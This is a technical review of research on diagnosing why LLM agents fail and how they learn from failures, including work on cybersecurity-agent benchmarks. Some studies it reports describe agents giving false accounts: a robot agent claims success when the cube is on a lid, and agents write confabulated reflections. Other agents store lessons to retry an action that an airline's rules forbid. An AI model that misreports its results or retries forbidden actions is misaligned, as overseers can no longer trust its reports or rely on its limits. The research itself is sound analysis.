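Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about the decisive step that is missing from its answers. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the hidden state at the end of each step to score how likely that step is to be decisive. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best of three prompting methods found the right step in 14.3% of short logs, while the probe found it in 47.6%. On long logs, the rates were 7.1% and 28.6%. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

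That name may overstate the finding. The probe learned from labelled examples, but the prompted model had none. Some of the probe's advantage could come from patterns in the benchmark, such as which agents usually make the decisive mistake or how early it tends to occur. A fairer comparison would also train the model to answer.

Zheng and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence that the model can use this information itself. Attention heads are the parts of a model that select which earlier text to use. The researchers looked for heads that tended to focus on the decisive step, then fed those heads' majority vote into the heads that most influenced the written answer. This "grafting" raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 30.2% on short logs and 10.7% on long ones. Grafting needs no label for a new log, but the researchers used labelled logs to find the heads.

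### Learning from failures without step labels

A verifier can collect failed runs automatically, but an expert needs about half an hour to label the decisive step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces SOAP, a method that learns from failed runs without step labels.

Most steps in a failed run are ordinary. SOAP collects the hidden states of all the steps in a set of failed runs and finds the main directions in which they vary. It then gives a high error score to any step that fits poorly with a selected group of these directions. However, the steps that look strangest are often consequences of the mistake, such as error messages and failed retries after one wrong click. SOAP corrects for this by passing some of their score back to earlier steps:

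$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}$$

S_i is the error score of step i, and w_{i,t} measures the model's attention to step i when it processes the later step t. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the later steps' scores to pass back. Suppose a wrong click scores 5 and the error message that ends the run scores 7. With γ at 0.6, the click's score rises to 9.2 and the error message's stays at 7, so SOAP selects the click.

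With the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of short logs, up from 39.2% without the correction, and in 34.5% of long logs, up from 33.3%. Giving the model the right answer to the question lowered accuracy to 43.4% on short logs and didn't change it on long ones. SOAP isn't entirely free of labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled steps in a fifth of the logs to choose its settings, including γ and the group of directions.

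### How the scores compare

The table gives the share of Who&When logs in which each method found the exact step that caused the failure. Where a study reports results only for the benchmark's two parts, the last column gives their average, weighted by each part's size in the full benchmark.

| Method | Model | Short logs | Long logs | All logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, 2025 | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% | 13% |
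| Direct prompt | Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 46% |
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% | 40% |
| AgentRx, run by Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | – | – | 38.6% |
| ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4% | 33.3% | 41.6% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | 43% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | – | – | 52.7% |

DeFA has the highest score, but it leads a plain prompt to Claude Opus 5 by only about 7 percentage points, which is roughly one standard error if we treat the two samples as independent. The researchers also tested Opus 5 and SOAP on only about half of the logs, because they used the rest for training or tuning, so we can't tell from the table whether a specialised method still helps once the model is strong enough. Deng and colleagues' comparison using the same models is better evidence that tracing links helps, though it doesn't include Opus 5.

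The choice of model can matter as much as the method. Three of these studies use CHIEF, an earlier system that builds a causal graph from the log, as a comparison. On long logs, CHIEF scored 3.5% with Qwen3.5-9B, 10.3% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 24.1% with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers planted errors in the runs. DeFA reached 76% to 80% on 300 of the benchmark's text runs, and ReCast reached 91.4% after training on other runs from the benchmark. Researchers can be more certain which step caused a failure when they planted the error themselves, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

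Scores depend heavily on the set-up. A judge that read the whole log at once scored 68% to 72% in Deng and colleagues' tests but only 21% to 33% in Jin and colleagues', where a random guess scored 26%. The two teams used different models and samples, and Deng and colleagues also accepted any of several answers where the benchmark allowed it.

### Locating a failure and explaining it

A diagnosis that identifies the right step but explains the failure incorrectly can still lead to a bad fix. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives separate scores for detecting that something went wrong, locating it and explaining it. The benchmark contains 1,821 labelled runs from text games, simulated households, grid navigation, science experiments, shopping and travel planning.

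GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, both fairly old models, each detected failures correctly in about 94% of runs. Failures in the harder games are frequent and obvious, which makes this figure less impressive. Detection fell to between 60% and 66% on travel planning, where the mistakes are subtle. Even when given the failure's correct location, GPT-4.1 chose the right category of failure only 56% of the time and Qwen3-32B 45%.

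Huang and colleagues also counted how many runs passed all three tests in turn. A run passed the location test if the steps the model named overlapped the labelled ones by at least 60%. Fewer than 30% passed all three, and the rest most often went wrong in explaining the failure.

Huang and colleagues then checked whether agents with a record of an earlier failure avoided repeating it. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the failure in 48.5% of cases when the model had correctly detected, located and explained the earlier one, and in 37.3% of all other cases. When the model had the right location, whether or not its explanation was correct, the rate was only 34.6%. Based on the reported group sizes, the rate was about 21% when the model had the right location but the wrong explanation.

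A precise but mistaken lesson may be worse than a vague one, because the agent goes to the right step but makes the wrong change there. The evidence for this is only a correlation, though, and failures that are hard to explain may also be hard to avoid.

The labels are uncertain too. Two models labelled each run independently, and a person settled their disagreements about the important failures. Before that review, the two models' agreement on where a failure occurred ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 depending on the task, where 1 is perfect agreement.

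### Why a hidden environment is harder

The people who labelled Who&When knew the right answer to each question, and they could open the websites an agent had visited to check whether it had overlooked the missing information. There may be no such evidence when a server drops requests without replying. An outsider has no page to open, so the labels could be guesses.

Zhang and colleagues also left out most of Magentic-One's runs on GAIA, one of their two sources of questions, because the long logs were too hard to label. The benchmark therefore contains fewer of the cases that people would find hardest.

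Who&When's labels are also experts' judgements about how corrected runs would have gone, because nobody carried those runs out. An accuracy of 50% therefore means a method agreed with the experts half the time. Agreement with experts is a reasonable standard when they can follow every step, but on a hidden system, a method could agree with them because both made the same plausible guess.

These benchmarks also require every failure to have a decisive step among the agents' actions. A failure caused by a filter that would block every available request has no such step, so a method that must always name one will misdiagnose it. Zhu and Pu's results suggest that many models would name a step even if "insufficient evidence" were an option.

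Re-running the corrected step could settle some of these cases, but only if the developer can restore the environment to its state just before that step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* says that a failure may come from a real defect, random variation in the model, a condition in the environment or a combination of these, and that current testing tools do little to help replay it. In a benchmark, the researcher can usually reset the target and repeat the earlier commands. On a live network, the owner may have since repaired the weakness or blocked the agent's address, so a corrected request could fail even if it would have worked the first time.

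## What diagnoses change in an agent, and how much they help

A diagnosis helps only if the agent changes before its next attempt. In the invented log, the agent waited five seconds for each report, although the service's notes allowed 40. A developer who knows this can add a lesson to the agent's memory, edit its scaffold or train its weights.

### Lessons in memory

The easiest change to make is to add a note that the agent reads before it tries again. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, the model writes a reflection on the feedback from a failed attempt and stores it for later attempts. For the invented log, a useful reflection would be "Wait at least 40 seconds before deciding that a report request has failed".

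Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), from 2025, organises the strategies an agent has collected into a structured playbook and revises it through small updates, according to *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Fan and colleagues tested both shared and single-target playbooks on security tasks. In the shared version, the agent carried one playbook through a whole benchmark, so a lesson from one target could affect its work on all later ones. In the other version, each target had its own playbook, which ACE revised over sixteen attempts. The 40-second lesson would suit a playbook for that one service, but a shared playbook would need more general wording, such as "check how long the service takes to reply".

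A note only helps if the model acts on it. The agent in the invented log had already read the 40-second figure in the service's notes and ignored it, so reading it again in a playbook might not have changed what it did.

### Edits to the scaffold

CyberEvolver can change what the agent reads beforehand, what it sees, and how its commands run. Fan and colleagues divide the scaffold into four layers. The table's last column gives an edit that would suit the invented log.

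| Layer | Contents | Possible edit |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The system prompt, with guidance on forming and testing explanations | "Test a second explanation before trying more variations" |
| Environment interface | The task prompt, with rules for running commands reliably | "Allow at least 60 seconds for a report" |
| Domain knowledge | Guides that the agent can load when it needs them | A guide to services that reply slowly |
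| Perception | The code and templates that turn raw output into what the model reads | Show "No reply within 5 seconds" in place of "No reply" |

A model edits the layers in this order, with a separate call for each. Every call includes the trace summary, the diagnosis, the agent's current code, the previous generation's changes and any edits from the calls just before it. The model can leave a layer unchanged. If an edit contains a syntax error or prevents the agent from starting, the system reverses that edit and keeps the others.

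One diagnosis can suggest several edits, and the first may be a bad one. CyberEvolver therefore uses a beam search, which develops several agents in parallel and continues with the most promising. The starting agent makes one attempt. If it fails, the model produces three edited versions, and each makes one attempt. The model then produces three edited versions of each of the two agents with the best progress scores, and the search repeats this step once. This adds up to at most 1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16 attempts per target.

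Fan and colleagues examined 12,546 edited agents. The domain knowledge layer had changed in 89% of them and the environment interface in 80%. The strategy layer had changed in 3% to 91%, depending on the model and benchmark. Within the domain knowledge layer, 70% of the changes created a file, 29% rewrote one and less than 1% deleted one. Because deletions are so rare, a guide based on a wrong diagnosis will usually stay in the library, although the scaffold offers the agent at most four guides at a time.

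### Updates to the weights

SEAL uses diagnoses in reinforcement learning to train agents that hold a conversation and call tools, such as a flight-booking service. After each rollout, a program labels every turn by working through a fixed list of conditions, without using a language model.

| Label | Condition | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention | The turn required no tool call, and the agent made none | 1.8 |
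| Spurious tool call | The turn required no tool call, but the agent made one | 2.0 |
| Empty turn | The turn required a tool call, but the agent made none | 1.5 |
| Instance mismatch | The agent's run and the reference run contain different objects | 0.6 |
| State mismatch | The resulting state is wrong | 1.0 |
| Response mismatch | The state is right, but the tools' responses are wrong | 0.9 |
| Pass | Both are right | 1.0 |

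Hu and colleagues use these labels in two ways. First, they use them to choose the hints that the agent sees during training but not at evaluation. For example, if many recent rollouts contain spurious tool calls, the next round includes an instruction to call tools more cautiously.

The second is to rescale the advantages in GRPO. The reward is still 1 for success and 0 for failure, but each rollout's advantage A_j is multiplied by a weight:

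$$\tilde{A}_j = w_j A_j, \qquad w_j = \sum_z p_j(z)\,\rho(z)$$

Here p_j(z) is the share of the rollout's turns with label z, and ρ(z) is that label's current weight. A failure label's weight starts at the value in the table and rises when the failure is common but rare in successful rollouts. The weight can at most double, and it never exceeds 2.

If two of eight rollouts succeed, plain GRPO gives each failed rollout an advantage of −0.58. Suppose half the turns in one failed rollout are spurious tool calls and the other half pass. That rollout gets a weight of 1.5, which changes its advantage to −0.87. If the failing turns are response mismatches instead, the weight is 0.95 and the advantage is −0.55. Hu and colleagues chose the starting weights to emphasise mistakes with clear evidence and an obvious repair.

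The labels identify the turns that went wrong, but SEAL applies one weight to the whole rollout, so it penalises the sensible turns too. The weights also have no effect on groups in which every rollout fails, because the advantages in those groups are zero. The hints can help with these groups, since they may lead to a first success on the next try.

These labels require a reference solution and access to the tools' internal state. The developer of a training server could supply both, but an agent on an unfamiliar server has neither. The labels are also coarse, and none would identify a wait limit that was too short.

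### Sixteen attempts with and without learning

Fan and colleagues gave CyberEvolver's unmodified starting agent sixteen independent attempts at each target, the same number as CyberEvolver. ACE also had sixteen when it kept a separate playbook for each target. The table shows the share of targets solved, averaged over four models. The one-day version of CVE-Bench includes a description of the vulnerability.

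| Benchmark | Targets | Starting agent | ACE, one playbook per target | CyberEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench | 192 | 25.7% | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| AutoPenBench | 33 | 44.7% | 48.5% | 65.9% |
| CVE-Bench, zero-day | 40 | 16.9% | 21.9% | 30.6% |
| CVE-Bench, one-day | 40 | 30.6% | 30.0% | 37.5% |

CyberEvolver solved more targets than the starting agent in all sixteen combinations of model and benchmark, by 13.6 percentage points on average. That consistency is hard to put down to luck, though the size of any single gap is uncertain because each combination had only one search. ACE's separate playbooks beat the starting agent by about 4 points and trailed CyberEvolver by about 10. (A second table in the same paper gives CyberEvolver one fewer solved target in five of the eight CVE-Bench results, which would reduce its lead over ACE to about 9 points.)

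For example, the starting agent spent its whole rollout on an approach that could not work in one web challenge, which only 4.1% of 1,096 teams had solved in the original competition. A later version noticed a signal in the site's replies that the starting agent had overlooked, and solved the challenge in 18 steps.

ACE, which uses a shared playbook, did much worse. Fan and colleagues report its results after four attempts, which average about 2 points below the starting agent's after the same number. ACE also uses its own solver, so the playbook may not be the whole reason. CyberEvolver beat the best human-designed agent for each benchmark by 14 points on average, but those agents also had only four attempts.

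The four models are no longer recent. Qwen3-235B dates from July 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 from August 2025, Kimi-K2.5 from January 2026 and MiniMax-M2.5 from February 2026.

### Fifteen targets against thirteen

These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the diagnosis contributes. To find out, Fan and colleagues removed one component at a time. They don't name the model or benchmark used for this test, but the full system's 37.5% matches their result for Kimi-K2.5 on the zero-day version of CVE-Bench. All the percentages also correspond to whole numbers of targets out of 40. The last row of the table comes from their main results for that setting.

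| Version | Solve rate | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full CyberEvolver | 37.5% | 15 |
| Without structured diagnosis | 32.5% | 13 |
| Without beam search | 30.0% | 12 |
| Without separate layers | 27.5% | 11 |
| Starting agent, sixteen attempts | 20.0% | 8 |

Removing the diagnosis had the smallest effect, a difference of two targets, which could easily be chance. Every version faced the same targets, so two versions can be compared only on the targets that exactly one of them solved. In the best case for the diagnosis, the full system solved the same 13 targets as the version without it, plus two more. If the diagnosis made no difference, the same version would solve both of those extra targets half the time (p = 0.5). The same best-case calculation gives p = 0.13 for the separate layers and p = 0.02 for the full system against the starting agent. The experiment therefore supports CyberEvolver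 as a whole, but the differences are too small to rank its components.

If the true success rates were 37.5% and 32.5%, it would take two independent samples of about 1,400 targets each to distinguish them reliably. Running the ablation on all four models and every benchmark would have given 1,220 model-target pairs.

In the version without structured diagnosis, the editing model still received a plain, step-by-step summary of the trace, from which it could work out its own explanation of the failure. Removing the diagnosis also removed the progress score. The ablation therefore tests whether a structured report and a score are better than a plain summary, rather than whether it helps to know why an attempt failed.

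### SEAL's labels worked only in combination

Hu and colleagues trained three models on 400 tasks and tested them on 400 others. Qwen2.5-7B solved 14.0% of the test tasks before training, 30.75% after plain GRPO and 40.25% after SEAL. SEAL's advantage over plain GRPO was 4.75 points on a smaller Qwen model and 8.25 points on a model already specialised in tool use.

They then tested the two uses of the labels separately on Qwen2.5-7B:

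| | Same weight for every rollout | Weights based on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hints | 34.75% | 35.50% |
| Hints based on recent failures | 34.50% | 40.25% |

The version with fixed hints and equal weights, neither of which depended on the agent's own failures, already beat plain GRPO by 4 points. Adding only one of the two uses of the labels changed the result by less than a point, while adding both raised it by 5.5 points.

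A plausible reason is that the weights only matter in groups that contain both successes and failures, and well-chosen hints can create more of those groups. But the extra benefit of combining the two is 5 points, with a standard error of about 4.8 if the four results are treated as independent. Hu and colleagues ran each version only once, so the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, and the extra benefit could be much smaller or absent.

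Incorrect labels probably weren't the main problem. An AI assistant that couldn't see the original labels chose the same label in 57 of 60 checks.

### Telling an agent the true cause

The clearest evidence that a diagnosis can help comes from robotics. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks with hidden traps. In one task, the agent has to put cubes in a box with an almost invisible lid. The arm stops about 2 centimetres short, the cube lands on the lid, and the agent often reports that the cube is in the box.

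Xie and colleagues took failed first attempts at eight of these tasks: 15 by Claude Opus 5.5, 18 by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 14 by GPT-6 Astra. They gave the record of each failure to a new agent running on the same model, which had one try at the same task. They repeated this with four levels of information, each adding to the one before, and ran every level twice.

| What the new agent learned | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
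|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 13 of 30 (43%) | 10 of 36 (28%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| How far the result was from the goal | 16 of 30 (53%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 14 of 28 (50%) |
| The hidden cause | 28 of 30 (93%) | 22 of 36 (61%) | 20 of 28 (71%) |
| A fix that works | 25 of 30 (83%) | 21 of 36 (58%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

Learning why an attempt failed raised agents' success rates by 33 to 50 percentage points compared with learning only that it had failed. The samples are small, but the improvement appeared in all three models and in both rounds. Every agent had the same number of attempts, so extra attempts can't explain the difference.

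The effect of adding a fix is much less certain. It lowered success by three runs for Opus 5.5 and one for Sonnet 5.5, and raised it by four for GPT-6 Astra. From the logs, Xie and colleagues conclude that agents given a fix tended to follow it mechanically, while agents that knew only the cause adjusted their plan as they went. That may be right, but chance could account for most of these differences, since Sonnet 5.5 got a different result in 28% of cases when it repeated the same task with the same information.

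These agents were given a diagnosis that was certain to be correct, because the researchers had built the traps. Agents that had to find the cause themselves did far worse. When agents running on the GPT models and Opus missed the cause, they blamed small movement errors in 51% of attempts and treated the odd behaviour as a normal part of the scene in 33%. In the main experiment, no agent removed the lid in any of 36 attempts at that task. Once Opus 5.5 knew about the lid, it succeeded in three out of four attempts. The table is therefore best read as an estimate of how much a correct diagnosis helps, and a model's own diagnosis will often help less.

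Xie and colleagues also turned their own analysis of the failures into five general rules for the agent's prompt. One is to test an assumption with a small, reversible movement. Another is to change a specific decision after a failure, such as which object to move first, and not just the speed or force. With these rules, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 90% of 120 task instances within three attempts, up from 75%, and used 30% fewer tokens. But they wrote the rules after studying failures on the same 40 tasks, so the benefit on new tasks could be smaller.

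### Repairing a failure and learning from it

CyberEvolver and the LEAF experiment measure repair, meaning success on the task the agent had just failed. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether lessons from failures help with other tasks. They used three systems that do not change the model's weights. ReasoningBank stores lessons in memory, SkillOpt edits a written guide, and Evo-Harness edits the scaffold's guidance on strategies and procedures.

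They ran these systems with up to ten models on household tasks, customer service, online shopping and web navigation. For each model, they selected tasks it had failed in all three attempts. The systems learned only from failed rollouts and had no access to the verifier's results. After each update, the agent retried the task it had failed, and it also periodically attempted a fixed set of new tasks.

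The agents repaired some of their failures. A few of these repairs might have happened on a plain retry, although the agents had already failed each task at least four times. On the new tasks, the agents improved little or not at all, and some got worse. Extending the training sequence to 800 household tasks made no clear difference.

Wrong diagnoses are part of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues inspected the updates by hand and found that 31% to 53% of Qwen3.5-27B's updates, and 25% to 39% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, missed the cause or named an unsupported one, depending on the system and environment.

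Correct lessons didn't transfer well either. When the researchers kept only the lessons they had verified, agents repaired slightly more of the original failures in all five comparisons. But in four of the five, they did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. Many of the correct lessons applied only to the steps and conditions of the original task, like the 40-second rule for one service.

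Zhao and colleagues then relaxed the restrictions for Qwen3.5-27B. Giving the system the verifier's verdicts, scores and comments slightly improved its results on new tasks. Letting it return to the environment for ten more turns to investigate a failure also helped a little. Learning from successful rollouts helped much more. A successful rollout contains a complete sequence of actions that works, whereas a failed one may show only that a particular step was a mistake.

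The comparison with successful rollouts isn't entirely fair, because the successes came from tasks the model had solved in all three attempts and the failures from tasks it had failed in all three. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning on easier or more typical tasks.

The poor results of ACE's shared playbook fit this pattern, but other systems have done better on unfamiliar tasks. EnactOpt's step-by-step diagnoses helped mostly when conditions changed, though the changed tasks were still variations on its training tasks. On a customer-service benchmark with unfamiliar tools, SEAL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 16.1% to 20.8%, while plain GRPO reached 17.2%. SEAL also learned from successes, because GRPO compares them with failures. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether CyberEvolver's edits to an agent for one target help it with another.

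### More attempts, stronger models and better logs

The simplest alternative to diagnosis is to put the same effort into more attempts, but CyberEvolver's starting agent gained almost nothing from attempts after its fourth.

They helped somewhat more in LEAF. Opus 5.5 failed its first attempt at 57 task instances that reset after a failure, and Xie and colleagues allowed it up to two more attempts at each. It solved 14 of the 57 with no record of its earlier attempts, 22 when it could see the earlier images, 29 when it could also read the robot's status reports, and 36 when it kept its full history, including its own reasoning.

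Agents that remembered a failure therefore did much better than agents that just tried again. But they had the trace itself, not a written diagnosis, and Lee and colleagues' work on Meta-Harness also found raw traces far more useful than summaries. A diagnosis may therefore help more than a blind retry but no more than giving the agent its earlier trace.

A stronger model can make a bigger difference than any of these methods. According to Fan and colleagues, OpenAI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex had solved 90% of CVE-Bench's zero-day tasks in single attempts. CyberEvolver solved at most 37.5% of the zero-day tasks after sixteen attempts. The figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI used 34 of the 40 tasks from version 1.0, which still had the grading faults described earlier, while Fan and colleagues used version 2.1. In LEAF, which gave both models the same tasks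 and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 20% of the task instances within three attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 75%. Xie and colleagues' five rules added another 15 points.

Diagnosis is still useful for strong models. Learning the cause helped Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra more than it helped the weaker Sonnet 5.5, which often understood the problem but got the repair wrong. But if a later model can find the cause by itself, a separate diagnosis will add less.

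The developer can also improve the feedback itself. Environment Tuning, the closest existing method to SEAL, replaces vague error messages with hand-written hints, introduces tasks in stages and rewards partial progress. Hu and colleagues trained the same three models with it, and the improvement over plain GRPO was about half to two thirds of SEAL's. A developer can make these changes on a training server, but not on a server that belongs to someone else.

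### What the diagnosis costs

A fair comparison also has to count the resources used to produce and apply the diagnoses. The main comparisons match the number of attempts, but most don't match or count some of the other resources.

| Comparison | Attempts | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| CyberEvolver and its starting agent | 16 each | CyberEvolver used 17.5% fewer tokens, perhaps without counting diagnosis |
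| CyberEvolver and ACE with separate playbooks | 16 each | CyberEvolver used about 30% more tokens |
| CyberEvolver and human-designed agents | 16 against 4 | Not matched |
| LEAF, with and without the cause | 1 retry each | The researchers supplied the diagnosis |
| SEAL and plain GRPO | 8 rollouts per training task each | SEAL took about 7% longer per training step |

SEAL's diagnoses take little compute because a program produces them. CyberEvolver's diagnoses require many model calls, and Fan and colleagues don't say whether their token counts include these calls. On a target that takes all sixteen rollouts, with 30 steps in each, the system needs about 40 calls to summarise and diagnose at least ten failures, and another 60 to edit four layers in 15 new agents. The reported saving averages about a million tokens per target, so if the counts leave out these roughly 100 calls, an average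 of 10,000 tokens per call would cancel the saving.

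## False diagnoses and the tests that catch them

A diagnosis can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with the evidence. In the invented log, a filter was wrongly blamed because the summary left out the wait limit. Diagnosers also guess at plausible causes when evidence is missing, blame sound decisions for results caused by bad luck, and turn single failures into general rules. Once such an error is in an agent's memory, later attempts can make it look better supported than it is.

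### Filling a gap with a plausible cause

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old logs of Reflexion agents, which learn from their own written reflections. The logs came from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 tasks and was told only whether each attempt had succeeded.

The agent wrote at least one reflection on 50 of the tasks. On 16 of these, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. One task was to put a cooled mug in the coffee machine. All 14 reflections on it were about a tomato and a microwave, although the environment restated the task at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, after the psychological term for mistaking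 an invented memory for a real one.

The 16 tasks took 7.6 attempts on average, and the other 34 took 1.5. Repetition correlated with the number of attempts (0.81), but this is partly due to how repetition is measured, since an agent that solves a task after one reflection has no earlier reflection to repeat.

To test whether the reflections did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and erased the agent's memory before every attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts with memory now took one attempt each. The agent failed the other 14 in all ten allowed attempts, and the researchers conclude that these were too hard for the model whatever its memory contained.

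That conclusion is doubtful. Their table lists between 2 and 14 attempts for those 14 tasks in the original logs, yet it also lists the original agent as solving none of the 16. The attempts for all 16 tasks total exactly 121, the number of reflections, as one would expect if the agent had solved each task after the listed number of failures. In that case, the agent with false reflections eventually solved all 16 tasks and the agent without memory solved two. Memory may have helped with the other 14, or the model may have changed between the original runs and the reruns. The experiment is good evidence that false reflections can hurt, but it doesn't show how often they do.

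Agents may be more likely to invent explanations for a failure when they are told only whether they succeeded. When the feedback included the unit test a program had failed, reflections became repetitive on 4 of 23 problems (17%), compared with 32% in ALFWorld and 82% in a simulated online shop. But these tasks differ in many other ways. In the shop, 56% of the repetitive reflections described the mistake, such as clicking the wrong item, without saying which requirement the item failed to meet.

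Naming the right object is also not enough. GPT-4o mini named it in all 142 of its reflections on the same 16 tasks but solved only two of them. Both models are old, and current ones would probably remember the task, but they could still get the cause of a failure wrong.

### Blaming a decision for bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a lesson drawn from a good decision that failed by chance discourages agents from making that decision. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools that could do the job. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

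1. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools, and assigned it a success or a temporary failure.
2. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions from ReasoningBank with small changes.
3. A fresh session of the same model saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item. It then chose which tool to use first in the next run.

Eleven models gave 90,084 answers. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before the main experiment began. The table shows the average share of answers in which the model chose the worse tool.

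| Previous run | Memory item | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | Lesson from that failure | 11.6% |
| Better tool failed | Lesson from a success | 0.4% |
| Better tool failed | Irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | Lesson from a failure | 0.2% |
| Worse tool succeeded | Lesson from that success | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded | Irrelevant fact | 0.3% |

After a chance failure, the lesson raised the share of worse choices by about 11 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 12.7). The lesson contained no new evidence, because the model already had the log and the result of the previous run. At the midpoint of each tool's range, choosing the worse tool lowers the chance of success by about 26 points, so the average loss is about 3 points per run.

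Some of these choices were defensible, because in half of the tasks a reader could reasonably take a recent failure as a sign that the tool was currently broken. The effect was 18 points in those tasks and only 4 points in the rest, where the log stated that failures were independent one-off events.

The models also differed. With the lesson from the failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. A lesson by Opus 5.5 described one failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Each model read its own lessons, so the weaker results could come from writing bad lessons or from misreading them.

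Lucky successes, which an agent could mistake for skill, had almost no effect. Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions may explain why failures differed, since after a failure the agent is told to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that something needs fixing. Nakayashiki also cites work by Wang and colleagues in which scaffold-editing systems added safeguards against failures that had never happened, partly because their instructions presupposed failures.

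Two changes to the instructions helped. Asking the writer to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one instruction for both successes and failures, which allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. None of the failures in this experiment came from a broken tool, so these instructions might also stop an agent from learning that a tool has broken.

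The study covers a single lesson read once. The lesson also reminds the model of the failure, so some of the effect may come from that reminder rather than the advice. In the three published examples where a lesson changed the model's choice, the lesson recommended switching tools after an error within a run, and the model applied this to its first choice in the next run.

### Turning one failure into a general rule

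A diagnosis may be right about one run but wrong about the agent's usual behaviour. *ProbeAgent* tests whether an error recurs in related tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject, data or file format. An error counts as the agent's own behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds of three or more new tasks, and as specific to the original task if it recurs in none.

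The researchers collected 239 explanations of failures and tested 119 of them within their budget. Of the 94 with at least three new tasks, 48 did not recur at all, 20 met the two-thirds standard and 26 were in between. So about half of the 94 would have been a poor basis for a general rule.

If an error doesn't recur, the original diagnosis may still be correct, because the cause may have been specific to that task. A rare error may also not appear in a small number of attempts. An agent that makes a mistake in 10% of attempts has a 39% chance of avoiding it in all nine attempts across three tasks. Recurrence shows that the agent repeats the error, but not that the error caused the first failure.

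Reliable tasks are hard to build. Of 1,451 candidates, automatic checks rejected 349 and a model reviewer rejected another 638, leaving about a third. The most common fault, found in 565 candidates, was a shortcut that let an agent succeed without doing the intended work. An average run then used between 112,000 and 3.5 million input tokens, depending on the agent.

Waiting for more evidence is simpler. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes a system that adds a new skill (a written guide for the agent) only after five observations. This makes the system less likely to learn a rule from one odd run, but it delays useful lessons. An agent with only sixteen attempts at a target would use almost a third of them to collect five observations.

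### How a false lesson confirms itself

Suppose an agent's memory contains the lesson "A filter blocks report requests, so vary the wording". On the server from the invented log, the next agent tries eight new wordings, waits five seconds for each and gets no reply. The trace now contains eight more failures that fit the filter theory, so a diagnoser may become more confident in it. But the result would have been the same if the reports just took longer than five seconds. A longer wait could show which explanation is right, but an agent following the lesson changes the wording instead.

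Lessons about what to avoid are especially hard to correct. Dixit and colleagues cite Du's warning that an agent that wrongly concludes an approach always fails will never test it again. In Nakayashiki's set-up, an agent that abandoned the better tool would get no more results from it. If the worse tool succeeds 60% of the time, the agent's first run after switching will probably succeed and appear to confirm that switching was right.

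*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls a stored lesson a "Self-Confirmation Trap" when it presents a mistake from the run it describes as correct. For example, an airline's rules forbid paying for a booking change with a travel certificate. An agent tries it, the system rejects the payment, and the agent blames the order of its steps. It then stores a lesson to use the certificate again with the steps in a different order.

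Three annotators checked the stored lessons from customer-service tasks with at least one failed run. When an agent wrote its lessons from a single run and stored them directly, 22% were of this kind. The share fell to 16% with ReasoningBank and 11% with a version of it that compares four runs. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons these percentages are based on.

They also measured the harm caused by false lessons. They selected new tasks for which the agent's memory had supplied a lesson confirmed to be false, then ran each task with that lesson unchanged, removed or corrected.

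| False lesson | Repeated the mistake | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Each row covers 60 runs, so each difference in success rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, or more if the runs repeat a small number of tasks. The improvement from unchanged to corrected is fairly convincing, but the two smaller steps could be due to chance.

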